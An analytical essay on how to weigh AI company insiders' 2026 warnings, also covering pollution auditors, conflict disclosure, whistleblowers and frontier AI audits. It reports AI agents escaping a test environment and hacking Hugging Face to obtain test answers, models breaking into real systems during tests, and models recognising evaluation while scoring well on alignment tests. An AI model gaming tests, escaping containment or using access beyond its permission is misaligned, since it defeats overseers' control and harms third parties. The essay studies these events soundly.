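Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than humans at forecasting. Recent results don't refute this, but the trend is against it. In May 2026, AI was still far behind the best professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals then beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

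Company insiders' mistakes were mostly about the world outside the laboratory. Musk and Hinton expected cars and hospitals to change much faster than they did. Amodei's warning about jobs may prove wrong in the same way. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Newport and the surveyed researchers instead underestimated what AI itself could do.

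With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's work on patchy expertise. Someone who trains AI models gets constant feedback on what the models can do and very little on how hospitals hire. The pattern also supports half of the argument against deferring to insiders. They have given us little reason to trust their predictions about society, but sceptics who dismissed their predictions about capability have mostly had to back down.

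### From capability to danger

Even if insiders were right that AI would improve quickly, they could still be wrong that it is dangerous, as the follow-up to the tournament shows. The sceptics already gave a 90 per cent chance to very powerful AI by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, then learning for certain that such AI was coming would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12 per cent to about 0.13. The worried group's estimate would rise from 20 per cent to about 23, leaving the gap between the groups as wide as before.

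This simple calculation leaves out timing. People would have less time to prepare for AI that arrives in 2030 than for AI that arrives in 2090, and the sceptics' argument relied heavily on the world changing slowly. Fast progress should therefore worry the sceptics somewhat more than the calculation implies.

How much a listener should learn from AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on why they were reassured about AI's dangers. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Anyone who gave that as their reason now needs a new one, or at least a much better argument that such AI is far away. Other sceptics, such as Narayanan, never relied on AI staying weak. He expects AI to become very capable, but thinks that companies and governments will adopt it gradually and that society can build defences along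 the way. The proof is almost no evidence for or against that view.

Testing such a view takes different evidence, and in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan tried to agree on what it would be. Cotra, who is much more worried than Narayanan, suggested checking whether AI companies were letting AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. Narayanan said that finding this would substantially change his mind. He also said he would worry if improvements in AI began to help hackers more than defenders.

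AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, a step in the direction Cotra described. But a company can let AI write code while people still decide what to build and whether to release it. Outsiders can test a released model's mathematical ability, but to learn how much authority a company has given its AI, they need the company's records or the word of an employee.

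## The dispute over AI insiders' warnings in 2026

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies publicly warned about the technology's dangers. More than 1,100 employees signed a letter in July, a researcher's resignation in September drew more than 100 million views online, and the heads of the largest companies called for a slowdown. Critics answered that the warnings were advertising, a way to shut out competitors, or the shared beliefs of a close-knit community. Some security experts saw the summer's alarming incidents as a familiar kind of computer break-in.

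### From the July letter to the November plan

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

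A week later, on 28 July, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

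Reports give different totals because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) and *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) put the announcement on a Monday, but 8 September was a Tuesday, the day given in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

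Some reports also make Coxon sound like a veteran of Anthropic, and others like a newcomer. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, starting at OpenAI in 2023, but had spent only the last four months at Anthropic, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Within about a day Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, largely agreed with Coxon.

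Amodei called for a slowdown that month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, backed the call.

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. Coxon volunteered to testify. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon thought humanity would probably lose control of AI on the current path, and that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

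In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the companies building the most advanced AI. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

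### What the witnesses had seen

VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that people inside AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early data on future models months ahead. Coxon had also helped build the models. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model capable, whereas many of the best-known researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety.

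Yet when Time asked what he had seen that made him leave, he said it was no single breakthrough. In the interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said things were speeding up and were not under control. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

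He did describe some things from his daily work. He said models often recognise that someone is testing them, although AI companies had already published examples of this. At the hearing he added that AI now writes most of the companies' code and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". That testimony is more useful because an outsider could not have known it, and the companies could refute it if it were false by showing how their staff review code.

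Turner gave the most detailed account. He said he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a deal between Google and the Pentagon. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed before the executives had finished evaluating the proposals. If accurate, this is some evidence of how Google treats objections from its own staff, but it doesn't support Turner's separate claim that there is a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover.

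Hubinger's reply, like Reginald Harris's confession, contained claims that need to be judged separately. The first was that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. He is one of the people best placed to know, and saying so is bad for his employer. The second, his estimate of more than 10 per cent, is a personal judgement about something nobody has observed. Nolan calls a survey's median of 10 per cent close to that estimate, but Hubinger's view is much gloomier because he was talking about the next ten years, while the survey question set no deadline.

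The strongest evidence of danger that summer was the break-in at Hugging Face, and it did not rest on anyone's word about what happened inside a company. Hugging Face detected the break-in, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own test. Kokotajlo told the council that the agents had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests before the break-in. He had left OpenAI in 2024, so he was interpreting a public incident, as an outside critic could have.

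### How many independent voices

Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton had all worked at Anthropic, and the last three were replying to Coxon. Anthropic employees who disagreed had little reason to join in. Coxon told Time that before he left, many colleagues agreed with him about the risks, but people tend to discuss resigning with colleagues they expect to sympathise.

Several of the witnesses were also worried before they had these jobs. Hubinger co-wrote a 2019 paper on how a trained model might pursue goals its makers did not intend, Turner had studied why AI systems might seek power, and Kokotajlo was writing forecasts of AI before he joined OpenAI. They are therefore unlikely to have invented their fears to promote an employer, but they also did not acquire those fears by seeing secret models. A company known for worrying about AI will attract worried people, who would probably agree with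 one another however its models behaved.

Coxon looks more like someone who changed his mind. He spent three years making models more capable, regrets it, and says it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that things could go wrong. He may have had doubts from the start, but the summer's incidents seem to have influenced him, so his warning probably depended more on the evidence than Hubinger's did.

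The July letter had signatories from more companies, so it is better evidence that the concern was widespread. But signing it carried little risk. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it with a statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may someday need to pace AI progress. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous. A person could also support building tools for a slowdown while thinking the chance of needing them was 1 per cent.

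The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he posted a similar warning that got 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the difference was mostly timing, since by September most Americans opposed new data centres in their area. He also cites the *availability cascade*, in which a belief, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

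### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its technology is powerful enough to end the world is making a good sales pitch. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an offering that would reportedly value it at close to $2 trillion.

The charge fits some speakers much better than others, and in particular it fits executives better than employees.

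| Speaker | Lost or risked | Kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, who resigned | His salary, and shares due to vest two months later | OpenAI shares, fame, perhaps a new career |
| Hubinger and Marks, still employed | Their employer's goodwill | Their salaries, and more attention to their field |
| Amodei, chief executive | Nervous investors, stricter rules | Control of the company, a reputation for candour, influence over the rules |

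Coxon said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still held shares in OpenAI, so he would profit a little if his warning made AI look more valuable and lose if it led to strict regulation. He also gained standing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and has considered becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditor. Still, few people would give up shares in a company about to go public just for a chance at that.

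Hubinger's remark would be an odd way to advertise Anthropic. An investor might like to hear that its models are frighteningly capable, but not that the company has no plan for controlling their successors. If the AI companies had planned a publicity campaign, it was going badly. VandeHei and Allen describe them as "in full panic" about public opinion that week, and politicians from both parties were calling for guardrails.

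Executives' views are harder to determine. Coxon wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Marks similarly wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This would be the reverse of NASA before *Challenger*, where managers were much more confident than engineers. It would also mean that executives' public warnings understate what they believe, whereas advertisers normally exaggerate. But both men were reporting impressions of private opinions, which outsiders cannot check.

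Executives' actions don't help much either. The bankers who bought houses in 2005 revealed that they didn't expect a crash, but AI executives are about as likely to keep building whether or not they fear the technology. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than any it had released. An executive who isn't afraid might do this, but so might a terrified one who expects a rival to build the same thing less carefully. Marks gives this expectation as one of the reasons AI developers continue, along with commercial incentives.

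American companies also have to disclose risks to investors before selling shares to the public. A chief executive who mentions catastrophe a few months before a listing may partly be protecting the company from later lawsuits.

### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

*Regulatory capture* means an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that public fear leads to regulation, and that expensive rules protect companies that can afford to comply from those that can't. Musk wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long before Coxon's post.

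He was responding to Parker Thayer, a researcher who found that many of the accounts that spread the post in its first minutes belonged to people who already warned of extinction. Thayer said these people were part of the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives away his fortune through a funder in these networks, Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, partly funds another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men have invested in Anthropic. According to Ough, they would say they invested to help steer a more careful company.

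Shared funders are a good reason not to count the accounts that spread Coxon's post as independent sources, but shared funding doesn't show that anyone paid him or told him what to write. People who have warned about AI for years would be the first to share a warning like his, whether or not they had coordinated.

The charge combines two theories that don't fit together well. One is that incumbents want moderate regulation that they can afford and newcomers can't. The other, which Thayer put forward, is that a well-funded operation wants Democrats to "regulate AI into oblivion". Anthropic's investors might profit from the first outcome but would lose a great deal of money from the second. Musk backed a slowdown in the same month that he complained of a psy op. These positions are consistent, since he may think that the danger is real and the publicity was staged.

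Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan is easier to assess because the plan's parts would affect companies differently. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for every company that needs them. That expense would be minor for a firm worth nearly $2 trillion but might strain a newcomer that had just reached the frontier. The waiting period works the other way, because if the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Narayanan and his co-authors argued, a 90-day delay could erase most of the leader's advantage. A small company that stays well behind the frontier might face none of these rules.

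Anthropic's other positions give the charge some support. It did not sign an industry letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In its own statement, Willison reports, it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it improved safety. Anthropic also said in the statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

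But a company can profit from the regulation of a real danger. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because advertising restrictions help the brand that is already the most popular, but cigarettes do cause cancer. Sacks's argument may be a reason to rewrite parts of Amodei's plan, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

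### A shared ideology

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere. David Karpf, who studies media and politics, argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that "these guys do believe what they are saying" but that nobody else should take their word for it. In his view, practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to improving its members' reasoning, where worry about superintelligence has long been common. He says their careers, fortunes and romances are tied to that community. He calls them ideologues and compares Rationalism to Scientology.

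Longino would worry about a community whose members share assumptions, friends and employers, but Karpf overstates how well this describes the insiders warning about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, came to the subject from decades of academic research on neural networks. In the largest survey of AI researchers, more than a third gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and they cannot all be Rationalists. An ideologue's warning is also not evidence that a danger is imaginary. Karpf's charge doesn't apply to a plain report either, such as Coxon's that people no longer check code carefully.

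Karpf predicted that such people would want the industry to regulate itself, or at most to reach agreements that governments would adopt. Amodei's plan counts against this prediction because it would let the government block training. Karpf also expects AI executives to abandon promises that become inconvenient. The Next Web's report that Anthropic dropped a commitment from its safety policy in February 2026 gives this some support.

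Cal Newport, the technology writer who suggested in 2025 that AI might not get much better, offers a similar explanation of motives but a more specific account of the danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger must really be worried about one narrow kind of system, one with hacking tools, a model without the usual safeguards, few limits on what it can do, and days to run without supervision. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no serious incidents. He says companies could stop building the dangerous kind with almost no effect on their revenue, so he guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence.

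If Newport is right about the revenue, the companies are not acting for profit, and the advertising theory looks weaker. But he is probably wrong about part of it, because AI companies hope to sell long unsupervised work. The OpenAI agents that solved the fluid-flow problem, for example, ran for more than three days. The companies could give up the hacking tools much more easily than these long runs.

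The scan of coding agents found no serious incidents in ten million records, which is only partly reassuring. Even if the scan would have caught every one, the true rate could still be as high as about three in ten million. At a hypothetical billion sessions a year, that would allow up to about 300 serious incidents.

### A familiar security problem

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, says in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far are generally "security incidents". He declines to predict the future and admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. If the immediate trouble is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, he thinks better security is the more attainable place to start.

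This is a sensible view from someone who has relevant skills and doesn't sell an AI model. He does have a stake, since companies pay firms like his to fix security problems. Another security executive, Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, is more worried. Existing defences are designed for human attackers, who need sleep, and she thinks a motivated group of 10,000 coordinated agents will eventually find a way through.

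In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It said then that these were failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

The July explanation suited Anthropic better, because a company can quickly correct a test set-up, while a reckless model is a fault in the product. Merck had a similar choice with Vioxx and preferred the explanation that protected its drug. Anthropic later adopted the explanation that was worse for it, shortly before it hoped to sell shares. Because this second account went against the company's interest, it deserves more weight than the first.

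The two explanations are also compatible. Somebody left a gap in security, and the models exploited it without being asked to. Better security would help in either case, but it would be enough in the long term only if the models did not get better at bypassing it.

### Reassurance from inside the industry

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified in New York that AI was already improving people's lives and that their companies were intensely focused on safety, according to the Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Listeners can learn very little from this, because the companies would presumably have sent people to say it whether or not it was true. Gioino also reports that the employees could not say how big the risk was, which is more informative.

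Some reassurances can be tested. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, while conceding that the consequences can be worse when they don't. An outside evaluator with access to the models could check the first claim.

Some claims about AI have already proved false. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in AI companies, told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, that people cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, but no such solution existed. Anyone could look up the firm's investments, so a careful reader had some reason to doubt the claim.

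Readers get no warning of a conflict of interest when writers don't disclose who pays them, and undisclosed industry ties make an insider look like an outside critic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises this problem in the debate over AI's risks. It also argues that demands for more evidence have long been used to delay regulation, including regulation of tobacco. David Krueger himself has a side in the debate, since he founded Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers.

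Most employees of AI companies have said nothing in public, but their silence is not a reason to feel reassured. Coxon said his colleagues stayed in their jobs out of a kind of fatalism. They accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

### Believing the danger but not the companies

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, responded to the company heads on 14 September in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take seriously their statements that the technology is dangerous.

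Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because a person whose word is worth nothing cannot give anyone a reason to worry. But a weaker version makes sense. An executive may know a lot about a danger and still propose a remedy that suits the company, so a listener can trust the warning more than the plan that comes with it. A good part of the case for concern also came from people and organizations other than billionaires. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems, and Hubinger runs a research team.

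Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies. Independent experts would have less reason than Amodei to favour such rules, but they would know much less about the models unless the companies gave them access.

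## How pay, access and legal protection change what each source is worth

Independent AI experts need pay and access to the models. If an AI company provides both, they may not stay independent for long. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much it matters who chooses, pays and checks an inspector.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a court order required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although auditing a textile plant should have cost around 40,000. At the lower price, auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements they reported.

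For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to it in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, typically ten days later. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the engineers' earned more.

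Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The auditors, whom the plants had hired, had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that nearly three quarters were just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the study's figures, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

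| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from a fund and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

A clean report lowered the chance of a violation only from 44 to 34 per cent under the old arrangement, but from 39 to 8 per cent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The same firms were therefore much better sources when the plants could not choose them.

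Pollution also fell at the plants with the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

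Duflo and her co-authors tested the changes only together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Paying auditors from a common fund would probably have done little if plants could still choose them, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work.

The method also works only for claims that people can check, as engineers can by measuring a chimney again ten days later. Nobody can run that kind of check on an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

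### Advisers who admit a conflict

Requiring advisers to disclose who pays them is much easier than changing who pays them. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that such disclosure can make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students and six jars holding an average of $18.16 in coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to other students, the guessers. The guessers saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they guessed. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and only one of the two groups of guessers with these advisers was told of the conflict.

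| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4. Listeners moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50 more than when the conflict was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

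The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset the students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000.

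Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Disclosure is therefore less likely to help someone listening to a toxicologist whose bias is sincere. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes how people may trust an adviser less after a disclosure and still be more likely to do what the adviser wants.

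Disclosure seems more useful when somebody can act on it. According to *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, disclosure can help if advisers can avoid the conflict. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, found that disclosure helped laypeople when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, though they were poor judges of when they needed one. A doctor who reads that a drug's maker paid for a trial can use that information much better if there is an independent trial to compare it with.

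### Who exposed corporate frauds

Auditors and advisers speak because it is their job, but many dangers come to light only when somebody chooses to reveal them. The best data on who makes that choice come from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board revealed the fraud.

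| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees were the largest group, but outsiders also mattered. The table may understate the employees' part, since some probably tipped off journalists in secret. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent. A big scandal helps a reporter's career more than a small one, and journalists who exposed a fraud tended to get better jobs.

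Access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, though this advantage disappeared in the weighted figures. Access alone was not enough, since auditors could see the accounts yet exposed only about one fraud in ten. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by someone else. Auditors' share of cases rose from 6 to 24 per cent after professional rules gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

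Employees faced worse consequences. Ten of the 27 employees in the sample seem to have hidden their names. (The paper gives this share as both 37 and 45 per cent, but its other figures fit 37.) Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Some could also expect a reward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Act applies particularly to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received an average of $46.7 million.

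The health-care group probably contained only about 20 cases, but the gap is large, and it remained after adjusting for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The reward does not seem to have attracted many baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. A whistleblower gets nothing unless the government recovers money, so such a reward should increase true warnings more than false ones. In contrast, a person can gain fame or investment from a warning before anyone knows whether it is right.

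Legal protection looked less effective. A 2002 law strengthened protection from retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it led more employees to come forward. The researchers had only about two years of data from after the law passed, so they could have missed a modest effect.

### Silence by contract

An employer can also make people promise not to speak. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake were about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

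Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. Before that month, an outsider who didn't know about the agreement might have found it reassuring that so few former employees criticised OpenAI.

An agreement like this makes the few remaining warnings more credible, because the people who give them sacrifice so much, but it makes everyone else's silence useless as evidence. Protecting whistleblowers has the opposite effect. In the worked example with invented numbers, insiders warned about 30 per cent of real dangers and 3 per cent of imaginary ones. Suppose protection raised those figures to 80 and 10 per cent, because speaking became less risky both for people who were right and for those who were mistaken or resentful.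 A warning would then raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 47 instead of 53. But silence would lower it to about 2 per cent instead of 7, and the listener would hear about far more of the real dangers.

### Whistleblower rules for AI companies

California has the most specific rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside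 the company.

The act covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so someone in the same job might not qualify. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not posts on X.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. But the directive only protects people who report a suspected breach of the law, and an employee may be worried about something that no law forbids. Also, most researchers at the leading American companies work outside the EU.

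US Senator Chuck Grassley, who had taken up David Graham's case over Vioxx, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covered reports of security flaws, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security. Because it covered dangers as well as violations of law, it would protect an employee who reported a serious risk that the company had no legal duty to prevent. Under the bill, employers could not use contracts to make workers give up these protections.

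If fraud is a guide, legal protection may achieve less than its supporters hope. Rewards are also harder to arrange for AI. In a health-care fraud case, the government can share the money it recovers with the whistleblower, but a dangerous AI model may not have cost the government anything. California's act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and even a reward of 30 per cent of that would be small compared with the company shares a senior AI researcher might put at risk.

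### What an outside auditor would need to see

Whistleblowers usually come forward after something has gone wrong. A company could instead give outsiders regular access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how this might work for the companies with the most advanced models. Most outside assessors currently rely on public information and released products. When a company gives them more access, it can strongly influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish.

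Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and have secure access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the minutes and decisions of the people in charge of safety. With that access, auditors could have checked Coxon's claim that people at AI companies do not review AI-written code carefully.

They also want audits to cover systems that a company uses only internally. The need for this became clear six months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's publicly released models could not have examined how the company ran that test.

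The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. At the second, which they want leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the third or fourth level. A listener who hears that a model "passed an audit" should therefore ask at which level, and also when, because a change to the model can make a finding out of date within days.

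Even with full access, auditors would have no agreed way to turn their findings into an estimate of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU and California both call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. People use general-purpose AI systems for almost anything, so engineers cannot list most of the ways one might fail, the way they can for a reactor.

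### Auditors with shares and auditors who want more work

The people best qualified to audit an AI company have often worked for one, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Coxon, for example, has considered working for an auditor and still held OpenAI shares after leaving Anthropic. An auditor who owned $2 million of shares in a company would lose $100,000 by reporting a flaw that reduced the company's value by 5 per cent.

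Selling the shares would solve this, but former staff of an unlisted company can often sell only when the company lets them. Having the auditor assess a rival instead creates the opposite bias, because a damning report could raise the value of the auditor's shares. Excluding all shareholders from auditing might leave too few people who understand the systems.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between companies and audit work, in either direction. The coin-jar experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. A waiting period is stronger, but the field changes so fast that a researcher who waits two years may no longer know how the leading companies train their models. One compromise is to let people who own shares in the companies explain the technology to an audit team, while people without shares decide what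 the report says.

Auditors who own no shares in a company can still depend on it, because they may want to be hired again, keep their access or get a job there later. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if it succeeds. They have more reason than most to believe that audits are worth paying for, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

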